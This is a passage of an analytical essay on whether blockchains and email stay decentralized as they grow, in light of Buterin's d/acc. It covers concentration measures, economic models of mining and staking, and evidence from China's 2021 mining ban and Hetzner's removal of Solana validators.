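# Does decentralized technology stay decentralized? The record of blockchains and internet protocols, and what it means for d/acc

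## What d/acc claims about decentralized technology, and how concentration is measured

Defensive accelerationism, usually written d/acc, is the view that society should speed up technologies that help people protect themselves ahead of those that help people attack, and should prefer kinds of protection that do not give more power to a central authority. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and returned to it in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). The name is short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

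That preference makes sense only if decentralized technology stays decentralized once millions of people and a lot of money depend on it. Bitcoin, Ethereum and email provide a record to check this against. Bitcoin has been running since January 2009 and Ethereum since July 2015, and email is decades older than either. The designers of all three let anyone with a suitable computer help run them.

### Why Buterin ties defense to decentralization

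Buterin wrote the 2023 essay partly in response to a "techno-optimist manifesto" by the investor Marc Andreessen. He agrees with Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delay does harm. He disagrees about direction, arguing that some technologies make the world better far more reliably than others and that people pursuing profit will not single them out. People in effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good, had already discussed this idea under the name "differential technology development".

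He sorts defensive technology into four groups. Physical defense includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Biological defense includes air filtering, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that anyone may manufacture. The other two groups concern information and differ in how easily reasonable people agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers attacks where they agree easily, such as breaking into a wallet or flooding a website, while info defense covers disputes over what is true, where agreement is hard. His favorite example of info defense is Community Notes, Twitter's fact-checking feature, which displays notes that users across the political spectrum approve of.

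Buterin's argument for joining defense to decentralization starts from geography. Switzerland gives its cantons large powers and settles major questions by referendum, and Buterin credits its survival in large part to its mountains. He says the same of Zomia, the Asian highlands whose anarchist societies the scholar James C. Scott described, and contrasts both with the open Eurasian steppe. In the 2025 essay, he argues that where attack is easy, people live with a constant risk of catastrophe, and eventually someone who promises to protect them takes power permanently. Looser forms of government can last where defense is easy, because people don't need such a protector.

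Buterin also argues that even a well-meaning central protector can be a source of danger. Using Covid as an example, he notes that research funded by several governments may have started the pandemic, and that the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus was airborne. He expects AI to make a bad central authority worse, because automated surveillance and robot armies would remove the limits of attention and manpower that used to restrain rulers. In a 2024 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours, he said that giving one organization all the power over AI would create a "Big Brother from which there is no escape".

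Mountains illustrate the argument well, but they are slightly misleading because nobody operates a mountain range. Most of the defenses that Buterin wants people to build have makers, maintainers and operators. If a few of these end up in control, people who rely on the defense depend on those few for protection. The political argument therefore holds for a given technology only to the extent that control over it stays spread out.

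Buterin accepts some central power in certain cases. In the 2025 essay, he considers what he would support if dangerous AI were perhaps five years away. His first choice is legal liability for harm. If he became convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. One design would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets it run only while three international bodies each sign an approval every week. This would be a form of central control, but it would need all three bodies to approve and could not exempt a favored user. He calls both measures temporary stopgaps. By May 2026, he was describing a related ideal as "sanctuary technology" in Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026), *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*.

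The history of cryptocurrency is relevant to d/acc, a programme that includes air filters and vaccines, mostly because Buterin connects the two himself. In *d/acc: one year later*, he describes d/acc as extending crypto's underlying values, including decentralization, censorship resistance and an open global economy, to other areas of technology. He also proposes crypto communities as early users and testing grounds, and crypto tools as components. Blockchains are therefore where people have tried these values longest, with real money at stake and public records. The evidence will apply more closely to some d/acc technologies than to others. A shared database of pathogen readings is much more like a blockchain than an air filter is, because somebody has to run the database, while the filter works alone once somebody has bought it.

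### The assumption in a form that can fail

The claim that decentralized technology spreads power is too vague to test. A testable version is that a system designed to be decentralized will still prevent any small group from having effective control after the system has run for years and grown large.

A system is "decentralized by design" if its rules allow many independent parties to run it, whoever runs it in practice. "Effective control" is the ability, whether or not it is used, to decide what the system does for everyone else, such as whose payment goes through, whose message arrives or what the rules will be next year. If effective control of a system that is decentralized by design returns to a small group, the system has recentralized, and the assumption has failed in that case. No exact number separates a small group from a large one, but a group that could settle a matter on one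 phone call is clearly small.

A fair reading of d/acc is that power can stay spread out if people keep working at it. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin reports that Ethereum's community worked deliberately to stop any one program from running more than half of the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from above 70% to under 45%, which he calls "the result of human intention and coordinated action". That experience makes him worry that trying to keep AI safe by having many developers build competing systems would create an "inherently unstable" balance. He also describes email as "very oligopolistic in practice", because the fight against spam has made it very hard to run one's own server or start a new provider. The d/acc claim is still testable, but the results are harder to interpret because a defender can always blame a failure on too little effort.

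People often make two weaker claims alongside the strong one. The first is that a decentralized system is harder to shut down. Suppose three firms assemble every block on a blockchain. If the police close one of them, the other two keep the blockchain running. But the three firms can agree to refuse a particular person's payments, so a system can be hard to shut down while a few firms control it. Being hard to shut down is still valuable, and for some defensive purposes it may be most of what matters.

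The second weaker claim is that users can leave. They can move to another email provider, sell a token, or fork the project, which means copying its code, and often its data, and continuing it under other management. A real possibility of leaving restrains whoever is in charge, but how much depends on what users would lose in contacts, money, or connections to the users who stay behind. A user who leaves one dominant provider for a nearly identical one is still under a dominant provider's control, which falls well short of what d/acc promises.

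### Blocks, tokens and servers

A blockchain is a shared ledger kept as a chain of blocks, each holding a list of transactions. Thousands of computers store copies, so the main problem is deciding who adds the next block. One person can open a million accounts for free, so blockchains weight participants by something expensive instead of giving each account a vote. In mining, which Bitcoin uses, computers race to solve a puzzle by trial and error, which takes about ten minutes on average, and a miner's chance of adding the next block is proportional to its computing power. Because a small miner might wait years for a reward, many join mining pools, which combine their members' power and share the income. In staking, which Ethereum adopted in September 2022, participants called validators lock up tokens as a deposit (at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency), and the protocol picks among them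 in proportion to their deposits. Many validators now propose blocks assembled by specialists called block builders, who pay them to do so. A party with most of the mining power can add blocks faster than everyone else combined, which lets it leave out transactions and reverse its own recent payments to spend the same coins twice, although it still can't spend other people's coins without their keys.

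A token is an entry in such a ledger that its holder can transfer. Whoever knows the secret key to an account controls the tokens in it. Many people find keys a nuisance and leave their tokens with an exchange, a company that trades tokens and holds the keys for its customers, an arrangement called custody. Some tokens, called governance tokens, also carry votes. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, keeps its rules, and usually its treasury, in code on a blockchain, and holders of its governance tokens vote on how to change the rules and spend the money. Normally one token gives one vote, so influence grows with wealth. Holders who do not want to follow every proposal can delegate their votes to another account while keeping their tokens.

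In a federation, independent servers exchange messages without keeping a common ledger. They use a shared protocol, which is a public set of rules for how machines communicate. With email, for example, a person whose account is at a company can write to a person whose account is at a university because both servers follow the same rules. Anyone may set up a new server without asking permission, but each operator decides what to accept from the others and can filter messages or close accounts on its own server. An operator's power does not depend on winning a majority. One that hosts 40% of all users has direct power over them and indirect power over everyone who wants to reach them.

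### Four measures and one example

Researchers mostly use four statistics to describe how concentrated such a system is. In each, n is the number of parties and p is a party's share of the total blocks, votes or users.

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) comes from the study of market competition. It is the sum of the parties' squared shares, HHI = Σ pᵢ², where pᵢ is the share held by party i. The index is 1 when one party holds everything and 1/n when n parties hold equal shares. Squaring makes large parties dominate the result. Some papers express shares as percentages, so the scale runs to 10,000 and 0.25 appears as 2,500.

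The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of parties that together hold a controlling share. If p₁, p₂, … are the parties' shares, ranked from largest to smallest, the coefficient is the smallest k for which p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ is more than one half. Srinivasan and Lee proposed it in *Quantifying Decentralization*, using data from July 2017. They set the cut-off at 51% but allowed for other thresholds where those apply.

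The Gini coefficient measures inequality by comparing each party's holdings with every other party's: G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄), where xᵢ is what party i holds, n is the number of parties, and x̄ is the average holding. It is 0 when all parties hold the same amount and close to 1 when one of many parties holds almost everything.

Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, measures spread in bits. A system with H bits of entropy has the same entropy as one with 2ᴴ equal parties, so 3 bits corresponds to eight equal parties. Higher values of entropy and the Nakamoto coefficient mean a system is more spread out, while higher values of HHI and Gini mean it is less so.

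If four block producers have shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10%, the HHI is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The Nakamoto coefficient is 2, because the largest producer has less than half and the two largest together have 70%. For the Gini coefficient, the differences between the six pairs of shares add up to 1.0. The formula counts each pair twice, which gives 2.0, and divides by 2 × 16 × 0.25 = 8, so the result is 0.25. The entropy is about 1.85 bits, the same as for about 3.6 producers with equal shares. The table adds three variations.

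| Case | HHI | Nakamoto coefficient | Gini | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four producers: 40, 30, 20, 10% | 0.30 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.85 |
| The same, plus 96 accounts that produce nothing | 0.30 | 2 | 0.97 | 1.85 |
| The same four, but one firm owns the two largest | 0.54 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| One producer with 51%, 1,000 equal small ones | 0.26 | 1 | 0.51 | 5.88 |

In the second row, the Gini coefficient jumps from 0.25 to 0.97 although nobody's power has changed. Srinivasan and Lee had the same problem with real bitcoin holdings. When they counted everyone on Earth, most of whom own no bitcoin, the coefficient came out above 0.99, and including every tiny balance had the same effect. They settled on a cut-off of 185 bitcoin per address, which they admitted was imperfect. The coefficient can also be misleadingly low. Ju, Valavi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are Crypto Ecosystems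 (De)centralizing?* that a system with one participant has a Gini coefficient of zero, the value for perfect equality, and so does a system with four equal participants. They conclude that the Gini coefficient measures inequality, not decentralization. That seems right, and a headline Gini figure for a blockchain should carry little weight unless its author says who was counted.

In the last row, one producer controls the chain outright, yet by both HHI and entropy it is more decentralized than the original four, in which nobody had a majority. Its entropy equals that of about 59 equal parties. *Statistical Confidence in Mining Power Estimates for PoW Blockchains* (2024) shows that whenever one party holds a majority, HHI must be above 0.25, while entropy can take any value. An HHI of 0.25 or less therefore rules out a majority holder, but high entropy does not. The measures differ because,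 as *SoK: Blockchain Decentralization* (2022) puts it, larger parties influence HHI more and smaller ones affect entropy more.

Ju and colleagues nevertheless recommend entropy as the general measure. It reflects both the number of parties and how evenly shares are divided among them, and it registers small changes, which is useful for following a trend over years. The Nakamoto coefficient stays constant for long stretches and then jumps, and it excludes everyone outside the controlling group. It also needs a threshold at which control changes hands, as in block production. Exchange trading and email have no such threshold, so a Nakamoto coefficient for email providers would mean little.

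Where thresholds exist, they vary with the chain and the kind of harm. *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (Ju, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives 51% for control of Bitcoin and 66.7% for Ethereum, then applies 51% to every chain to simplify comparison. On Ethereum, slightly more than a third of the stake is enough to stop new blocks from becoming final. Under a one-third threshold, the largest producer in the example could do this alone with its 40%, so the coefficient would fall from 2 to 1 even though the shares are the same.

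The Nakamoto coefficient, at the right threshold, comes closest to testing the assumption above because it counts how many parties would have to agree. HHI is a reasonable substitute where no threshold exists, and entropy is good for tracking trends.

### Whom to count, and where

All four formulas need a list of shares, and compiling that list is harder than applying the formula. *SoK: Measuring Blockchain Decentralization* (Ovezik, Karakostas and colleagues, 2025) divides the measurement into three choices: which resource to look at, how to work out who has it, and which formula to apply. The first two can matter more than the formula, though most public argument is about the formula. In *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, Liu, Ji and Lin (2026) found that the HHI of one token's holdings varied by a factor of 21 depending on which defensible method they used.

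The third row of the table shows the most common mistake, which is to treat each account as a separate owner. A ledger records accounts but not who owns them. Counting four producers separately gives an HHI of 0.30, but if a single firm owns the top two, the HHI is 0.54 and that firm holds a majority. Ju and colleagues, in the 2026 paper, accept that no scalable method exists for detecting when one owner has many nodes, so they describe their own figures as best-case approximations. Splitting an owner into several accounts always makes a system look less concentrated, so this error casts less doubt on a finding of high concentration than on a finding of low concentration.

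Pools and exchanges are hard to count for a different reason, because one name represents many people. A pool may combine the work of thousands of miners, and an exchange's account may hold the savings of a million customers. Whether to count one party or thousands depends on the question. A study of wealth should count the customers individually, while a study of control should count whoever makes the decision. A pool that chooses the contents of its members' blocks therefore counts as one party in a study of control, at least until the members leave.

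A blockchain has several layers that different people can control: block production, voting, the software, the hosting, and the services through which users reach it. Srinivasan and Lee propose computing the Nakamoto coefficient for each essential layer and taking the lowest, reasoning that an attacker needs only one way in. By that standard both Bitcoin and Ethereum scored 1 in 2017, because most participants on each network ran the same program; on Ethereum, 76% ran one called geth. The developers of such a program can publish a bad update, but users can decline to install it, and Srinivasan and Lee take no position on whether this amounts to effective control. They also show that the score depends heavily on what is counted as essential. Ethereum scores 1 because of Buterin if "founder and spokesman" is included, and Bitcoin scored 1 at the time because of China if countries with large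 mining capacity are included.

Taking the minimum suits layers where capture is catastrophic, but it suits others less well. Ju and colleagues note in the 2025 paper that, for applications built on a chain, having many providers serves competition more than security. A marketplace with a 60% share can overcharge its customers, but that share doesn't let it rewrite the ledger. A concentration figure is therefore relevant to the assumption only when accompanied by an explanation of what control over that layer allows.

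## Economic models of why open systems concentrate

Economists and computer scientists have built models in which a few participants end up with most of the control even though everyone is free to join, as in Bitcoin, Ethereum and email. Free entry should work against this, because a participant that grows too powerful should attract competitors. The models attribute the concentration to different causes, and therefore imply different ways to prevent it.

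### A contest with unequal costs

Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, treat mining as a contest for a fixed prize. Bitcoin's protocol pays out new coins at a set rate, however many machines miners buy. Each miner chooses how much computing power q to buy, pays c for each unit, and receives a share of the prize equal to its share of all the power. If the prize is worth 1 and Q is everyone's power added together, the profit of miner i is

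qᵢ/Q − cᵢqᵢ.

A miner keeps buying until the next machine earns exactly what it costs. Each machine earns a little less than the one before, because it takes some of its reward from the miner's own earlier machines. For a miner with share xᵢ = qᵢ/Q, one more unit of power brings in (1 − xᵢ)/Q. Setting this equal to cᵢ gives xᵢ = 1 − cᵢQ. The shares of the n active miners must add up to 1, so Q = (n − 1)/Σc, where Σc is the sum of their unit costs. The share of miner i is therefore

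xᵢ = 1 − cᵢ(n − 1)/Σc.

If all n miners have equal costs, each gets a 1/n share and mining stays spread out. Suppose instead that three miners have costs of 1, 1.1 and 1.5. The costs add up to 3.6, so each miner's share is 1 − cᵢ/1.8, which comes to 44%, 39% and 17%. The third miner's costs are 50% higher than the first's, but its share is well under half as large. In this model a miner's profit, as a fraction of the prize, equals the square of its share, so the cheapest miner keeps about 20% of the prize as profit and the most expensive keeps less than 3%.

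A fourth miner with a cost of 2 stays out even though nobody excludes it. With the other three already mining, a unit of computing power earns at most 1.8, so the newcomer's first machine would lose money. By Arnosti and Weinberg's test, a newcomer stays out if the percentages by which cheaper miners undercut it add up to at least 100%. Here the three miners undercut it by 50%, 45% and 25%, a total of 120%.

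Small differences in cost are enough to produce this result. In one example, the miners' costs are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so all are less than twice the lowest. Only seven miners take part, no matter how many others would like to, and two of the seven control more than two thirds of the mining power.

Economies of scale increase concentration further. Large miners get bulk discounts and cheaper cooling, and they lose fewer blocks when two miners find one at nearly the same moment. Arnosti and Weinberg model this by making rewards proportional to q^α, with α slightly above 1. Any miner with a share below 1 − 1/α then loses money, which leaves room for at most 21 miners when α is 1.05 and 11 when it is 1.1, even if their costs are identical. Size can also protect an inefficient incumbent. With very strong economies of scale (α = 2), two miners can split the reward while a third, whose costs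 are 29% lower, has nothing to gain by entering.

The assumption of a fixed prize is fair for Bitcoin if the prize is measured in coins, but not in dollars. Arnosti and Weinberg accept that the price might fall if mining became alarmingly concentrated, which would give large miners a reason to hold back, but they leave this effect out of their model. Four pools already made more than half of all blocks when they wrote, so they were explaining known concentration and predicting only that it would last.

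### Why miners do not all join one pool

Those four pools did not own most of the machines working for them, and the contest model can't explain why the owners joined, because it assumes miners care only about average income. *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes that miners dislike risk. Bitcoin adds about 52,600 blocks a year. A miner with one 52,600th of the computing power finds one block a year on average, but has a 37% chance of finding none in a given year. In a pool with a tenth of the network's power, the same miner's yearly income typically varies by about 1.4%.

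The largest pool offers the steadiest income of any single pool, but miners can get the same steadiness by spreading their machines over several pools. Suppose one pool has 30% of the network's computing power and another has 20%. A miner who puts 60% of its machines in the first and 40% in the second has an income exactly as steady as in a single pool with 50%, so the pools don't need to merge to reduce miners' risk.

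In the model, fees then make large pools grow more slowly than small ones. Each new machine reduces what existing machines earn, and the manager of a large pool has more existing machines to protect, so large pools charge higher fees. Cong and colleagues report that data from Bitcoin pools fit this pattern. They also find that sharing risk has a drawback, because it makes mining more attractive and so leads miners to buy more machines and use more electricity.

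The model is a good answer to the claim that pooling must end in a monopoly, but a much weaker reason to expect many small pools. It relies on miners comparing fees and dividing their machines among pools. Miners in the model also have no reason to care who chooses the contents of their blocks, so they may be happy with five pool managers. Some machine owners also still have lower costs than others.

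### Why the rules cannot simply favor small participants

*Impossibility of Full Decentralization in Permissionless Blockchains* (Kwon, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows why paying small participants more per machine or per coin fails to prevent concentration in a system that does not identify its participants.

Suppose the chance of producing the next block is proportional to the square root of a participant's power. Someone with 100 units then has only ten times the chance of someone with one unit, and if both reinvest what they earn, the smaller one gradually catches up. But the larger participant can open 100 accounts with one unit each. Together those accounts have 100 times the chance of the small participant, who then no longer catches up. The designer could discourage extra accounts by cutting the reward as their number grows, but then separate people would earn more by combining into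 one account. Kwon and colleagues prove that if every account is to earn something, only a reward proportional to power gives people no reason to split or merge accounts. Under that rule, large and small participants grow at the same rate on average, so the gap between them tends to persist.

The designer needs a "Sybil cost", which makes one person running ten nodes (computers taking part in the network) pay more than ten people running one each would pay in total. The name comes from the Sybil attack, in which one person creates many false identities. An entry fee doesn't achieve this, because the tenth node costs the same whoever owns it. Identity checks would, but then somebody has to do the checking and everyone has to trust them. Kwon and colleagues examined the 100 largest coins of September 2018 and found no mining or staking coin with a full Sybil cost.

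Without one, Kwon and colleagues estimate, a participant who starts with a ten-thousandth of the richest participant's power has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of ever catching up. In the Bitcoin pool they examined, the median miner had less than a 15,000th of the largest miner's power.

The title overstates this somewhat. Kwon and colleagues note that they have shown the probability to be less than 1, which is not strict impossibility. They also define full decentralization as nearly equal power among many participants, but power can be very unequal without a small group controlling the system. If 100 participants hold 0.9% each and another 1,000 hold 0.01% each, the largest have 90 times the power of the smallest, but it still takes 56 of them to form a majority. The most important result here is that an open system without identity checks mostly reproduces the distribution of wealth outside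 it, and its reward rules can do little to correct that.

### Staking rewards and the rich

*Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (Roşu and Saleh, 2020) shows that staking does not, on average, increase the inequality it inherits. Critics often say that it does, because the largest holders collect the most rewards and can stake those too.

In one model, ten investors hold one coin each. The protocol picks an investor at random, in proportion to holdings, and gives that investor a new coin. Each investor's share rises from 1/10 to 2/11 with probability 0.1 and falls to 1/11 with probability 0.9, so the expected share is 0.1 × 2/11 + 0.9 × 1/11 = 1/10. Expected shares also stay the same when investors start with unequal holdings. A rich investor wins more often but loses more share whenever someone else wins, and the two effects cancel out.

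Luck can still move people away from the average. If each round's reward is one coin, someone who starts with one of only two coins is equally likely to end up with any share. Someone who starts with 1,000 of 2,000 coins ends up close to half, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. Shares therefore stay near their starting values as long as rewards are small compared with the existing coins and grow more slowly than the total supply.

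The average result assumes that holders are selected in proportion to their holdings and that whoever is selected receives the same reward. The model also assumes that every coin is entered in the draw, whereas Ethereum holders who do not stake lose share to those who do. Roşu and Saleh extend the result to trading by assuming that holders are indifferent to risk and all face the same price. Under those assumptions, nobody expects to profit from hoarding, but people who sell their rewards to cover living expenses still lose share to people who can afford to keep them. Roşu and Saleh also warn against taking their result as support for voting by stake, because the largest holders may not be the best informed.

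*Consensus Power Inequality* (Tylinski, Satybaldy and Tasca, 2025) found that power on Ethereum was more unequal after the switch to staking, while Ju and colleagues, using entropy, found that it was more spread out. Neither finding directly tests Roşu and Saleh's model, which covers how rewards affect people who already hold coins, because the switch also changed who takes part and through which services.

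### Unequal skill at building blocks

Equal rewards are a doubtful assumption on a busy blockchain. Whoever assembles a block decides which transactions go in and in what order, and this can be worth a lot of money. For example, a trader who sees a large purchase coming can profit by buying just before it and selling just after. Some block producers have better software for finding such opportunities, or receive transactions privately.

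Bahrani, Garimidi and Roughgarden (2024), in *Centralization in Block Building and Proposer-Builder Separation*, model this by letting some producers earn more than others from the same block, while staking costs everyone the same. Mathematically, earning twice as much per block has the same effect on shares as paying half as much in Arnosti and Weinberg's contest. If the best producer has k rivals that are each at least γ times as good at extracting value, where γ is between 0 and 1, its share of the stake is at most

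1 − γk/(k + γ).

A producer with a single rival half as good can hold a 67% share. With ten rivals at least 90% as good, it can hold no more than about 17%. Adding rivals does not lower the best producer's share much if they are all mediocre. Even against many producers half as good, it can hold slightly more than half.

Producers in that version choose how much to stake, but Bahrani and colleagues also study producers who reinvest everything they earn. In that case, even a small steady advantage eventually gives the best producer nearly all the stake, but this can take a very long time. Ignoring luck, a producer that starts with 10% of the stake and earns 50% more per block than everyone else reaches a third when the total stake has grown about 27-fold. If it earns 10% more, the total has to grow more than four-millionfold. Bahrani and colleagues likewise find that cutting the advantage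 from 50% to 10% can slow the process by about five orders of magnitude. Even 27-fold growth would take over a century if rewards added 3% a year to the stake. So compounding, which critics of staking usually worry about, looks like a weak force compared with skilled producers' decisions to stake more because it pays them better.

Ethereum's remedy is to leave block assembly to builders, who bid against one another. If every validator takes the highest bid, a block is worth the same to all of them, so the equal-reward assumption holds again. Some validators may also build blocks themselves, but Bahrani and colleagues prove that this gains them little if there are many equally skilled builders, no validator is better at building than they are, and enormous windfalls are rare. The possible gain shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of builders, and they suggest five as a realistic number,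 so the guarantee is not strong in practice.

Even when the remedy works, it only moves the skill advantage to the builders. In *Centralization in Attester-Proposer Separation*, Pai and Resnick (2024) noted that three builders made over 90% of blocks. They argued that a plan to sell block-proposal rights in advance would entrench the best builder, because it would value those rights most and buy them all.

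### Protocols without tokens

Email has no block rewards, so these contest models do not apply to it. Economists usually explain concentration in services like email by a combination of network effects and switching costs. A service has a network effect if it becomes more useful to each user as others join. Switching costs are what a user loses by moving to another service, such as an address that friends know or an archive of old messages.

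Suppose somebody has 100 contacts, 90 on a large service and 10 on a small one, and values being able to reach each contact at $1 a year. If the services cannot exchange messages, the small one has to be better by $80 a year, plus the cost of moving, before this person will switch. An open protocol is supposed to remove the $80 barrier by letting every message through, leaving only the cost of moving. But if a quarter of the messages between the two services go missing, $20 of the barrier remains. The network effect is proportional to the share of messages lost. The large service has a good deal of influence over that share because it decides which incoming messages to accept, and it loses less than the small one when the connection is poor.

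Spam makes this harder to fix, for a reason close to Kwon and colleagues' identity problem. Spammers can set up new servers cheaply, so it makes sense to distrust any server with no history, even though some belong to honest newcomers. The cost of filtering is also largely fixed. A filter that costs $1 million a year costs $1 per user for a provider with a million users and $100 per user for one with 10,000. This concentration can happen without anyone planning a takeover. Users might all be better off if they moved together to smaller providers, but each does worse by going first.

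### When the models predict lasting spread

Power stays spread out in these models only if the leader has competitors nearly as good as it is. Free entry alone is not enough in any of them. Under Bahrani and colleagues' formula, three rivals would each have to be at least 86% as good as the largest producer to guarantee that it stays below a third of the stake. Ten rivals would each have to be at least 71% as good, and no number of rivals less than two thirds as good would suffice. Size must also bring little advantage, and miners or users must be able to easily divide their business among several providers and actually do so. In staking, rewards have to be nearly equal and the tokens widely held from the start. For a protocol like email, messages have to get through reliably between large and small servers, and people need to be able to take their addresses and contacts with them when they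 switch providers.

Protocol designers control only some of the causes of concentration. They can write the reward rules, limit who sees transactions early, or make addresses portable, but they cannot equalize electricity prices, trading skill or wealth.

The models cannot show how large these gaps are in a real system. Most describe where a system settles, but not whether it takes a month or a century to get there. They also assume that participants care only about money and act alone. This leaves out secret agreements, which would make control more concentrated than the shares suggest, and deliberate efforts to spread power, such as the Ethereum community's campaign to reduce its reliance on one program.

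Different causes can also produce the same pattern. Cheap electricity and economies of scale both leave a few large miners, so mining shares alone are not enough to identify which one was responsible. Some causes could, in theory, either increase or reduce concentration. Ju and colleagues point out that when participants can easily move or replace the resources they need, small participants can return quickly after a disruption, but rich ones can also expand faster.

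## A randomized trial and four outside shocks

To find out what makes a system concentrate, researchers need something to change for reasons unrelated to how concentrated it already was. Researchers at MIT made such a change themselves, using random assignment. On four other occasions, a government, a hosting company or a software upgrade changed the conditions for a running blockchain, and the public record of blocks shows what followed.

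### Students choosing a wallet

*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment that distributed bitcoin to all 4,494 undergraduates at MIT. The researchers first wrote it up in 2017. Students had to choose a wallet, the program or service that manages the keys to a person's tokens. The wallets protected privacy to different degrees, and some were bank-like services that held the keys for their users. The researchers randomized the order in which students saw the featured wallets. Because the order was random, any difference in choices between students who saw a given wallet first and those who saw it further down came from its position on the screen.

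That position had what Athey and colleagues call a "tangible effect" on the wallet students ended up with, often against their own stated privacy preferences. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data, and telling them more about the trade-offs did not help.

The experiment measured privacy, but its result has a fairly direct implication for concentration. Suppose four wallets are equally popular and one person in ten takes whatever is at the top of the list. If each person sees the wallets in a random order, each wallet still gets 25%. If everyone sees the same list, as they would in an app store, the top wallet gets 32.5% and the others get 22.5% each. Cong and colleagues expected several mining pools to survive because miners compare fees and divide their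 machines among pools. People who won't scroll past the first option are unlikely to compare wallets or spread their use across several.

The students chose only once, on one campus, where to keep money they had been given, and someone moving their own savings might choose more carefully. Still, this is the only evidence here in which researchers controlled the cause, and it concerns users, whom most of the economic models leave out.

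### Resources that are easy to move

Ju and colleagues (2026) test whether a blockchain stays decentralized more easily when the resource needed to run it is easy to acquire, deploy and redeploy, a property they call "resource flexibility". Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips built for Bitcoin's puzzle and useless for other work. Ethereum's miners mostly used GPUs, the graphics processors in gaming computers, which they could resell or put to other uses. Staking needs tokens, which a holder can reassign to a validator on another server within hours.

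If a disaster forces everybody to move, only the largest ASIC owners can afford to ship heavy machines abroad and wait for income, so mining should become more concentrated. GPU owners should cope better, and stakers best. Flexible resources should also let more people join. Ju and colleagues accept that this might not spread control, since easier entry may add small participants while the same few remain the largest.

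They test the idea on three events, using the number of blocks each account produced each day. The table gives their main estimates, with entropy also converted into the number of equal-sized producers that would give the same entropy. The last column is the Nakamoto coefficient, which has decimals because it is averaged over many days.

| Event | Compared with | Entropy before (bits) | Change (bits) | Equivalent equal producers | Producers needed for a majority |
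|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's mining ban, May 2021 (Bitcoin) | Ethereum | 3.69 | −0.21 | 13 → 11 | 4.6 → 4.2 |
| Hetzner's shutdown, November 2022 (Solana) | A blend of four chains | 8.79 | −0.38 | 442 → 340 | 55 → 49 |
| Move to staking, September 2022 (Ethereum) | Its own earlier trend | 3.87 | +1.27 | 15 → 35 | 3.0 → 4.3 |

### China's mining ban

China banned all crypto mining in May 2021, and local authorities enforced the ban over the following months. Bitcoin's total computing power fell by 51% from its peak and Ethereum's by 26%. Ju and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in Ethereum's entropy after the ban from the change in Bitcoin's. Anything that affected both chains equally, such as a general fall in crypto prices, cancels out. The method assumes that the two chains would have moved in parallel without the ban, as they roughly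 did in the ten months before it.

Relative to Ethereum, Bitcoin lost 0.209 bits. Its HHI rose by 0.012, to about 0.11, even though about five more accounts produced blocks, so the loss came from a less even division of the blocks. Bitcoin had not recovered 180 days after the ban, when the coefficient was −0.36 bits, worse than the −0.22 at the start. Ju and colleagues write that recovery took over six months, but their estimates don't show whether Bitcoin recovered after that.

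The obvious objection is that the ban hit Bitcoin harder. Ju and colleagues cite estimates that China had about 75% of Bitcoin's mining and 25% of Ethereum's. They therefore control for exposure, measured by each chain's fall in computing power. The effect barely changes, from −0.209 to −0.201, which they take as a sign of robustness.

This control cannot work with only two chains. After the ban it equals 0.511 for Bitcoin and 0.258 for Ethereum every day, so it shows only which chain is which and whether the ban has happened. Adding it just splits the original estimate into two parts. The exposure coefficient is −0.032, and −0.201 + (0.511 − 0.258) × (−0.032) = −0.209, the original estimate. These data cannot separate the effect of inflexible chips from the effect of a larger shock.

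Other checks also weaken the result. When Ju and colleagues let the effect vary with each chain's fees, transaction numbers, block size and computing power, the entropy estimate shrinks to between −0.11 and −0.02 and loses statistical significance, although they describe it as robust. The timing is also a problem. When they separate the months of enforcement from the months after, Bitcoin shows no significant relative loss of entropy during enforcement and a loss of about half a bit from August 2021, when computing power was already recovering. Large operators coming back first could explain this, but so could other events that affected Bitcoin that autumn.

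What they measured also differs from what the hypothesis is about. The small accounts that vanished after the ban had contributed only about 0.015% of the network's mining power. Most of the movement was between mining pools. Pools belonging to the exchanges Binance and Huobi shrank, while Antpool and ViaBTC, both headquartered in China, grew. Miners can switch pools without moving a machine, so a change in pool shares is weak evidence of how hard ASICs are to ship.

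The small size of the change is the more interesting result for d/acc. China hosted much of the world's Bitcoin mining when it outlawed the practice. Half the computing power disappeared within weeks, yet the equivalent number of equal producers only fell from 13 to 11. By August, 22% of Bitcoin mining was in China again, according to Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance figures reproduced by Ju and colleagues. Bitcoin proved very hard to shut down, but it was fairly concentrated before the ban and remained so.

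### Hetzner removes Solana's validators

Hetzner, a German hosting company, prohibits crypto activity on its servers. On 2 November 2022 it enforced the rule against Solana, a staking blockchain, and validators with almost a fifth of Solana's active stake went offline. It left Ethereum's validators alone and has never explained why.

Solana's block production was much more spread out than that of the other chains, so Ju and colleagues compared it with a weighted blend of Gnosis, Ronin, BNB and Ethereum. Over the ten days before and after the shutdown, Solana lost 0.378 bits relative to the blend, and about 326 validators stopped producing blocks. They report a standard error of 0.001 for that estimate but 0.73 for a nearly identical one elsewhere in the paper. With errors as large as the second, the effect is not significant over any period they tried. This uncertainty matters more for claims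 about the recovery than for the initial drop, which anyone could see on the day.

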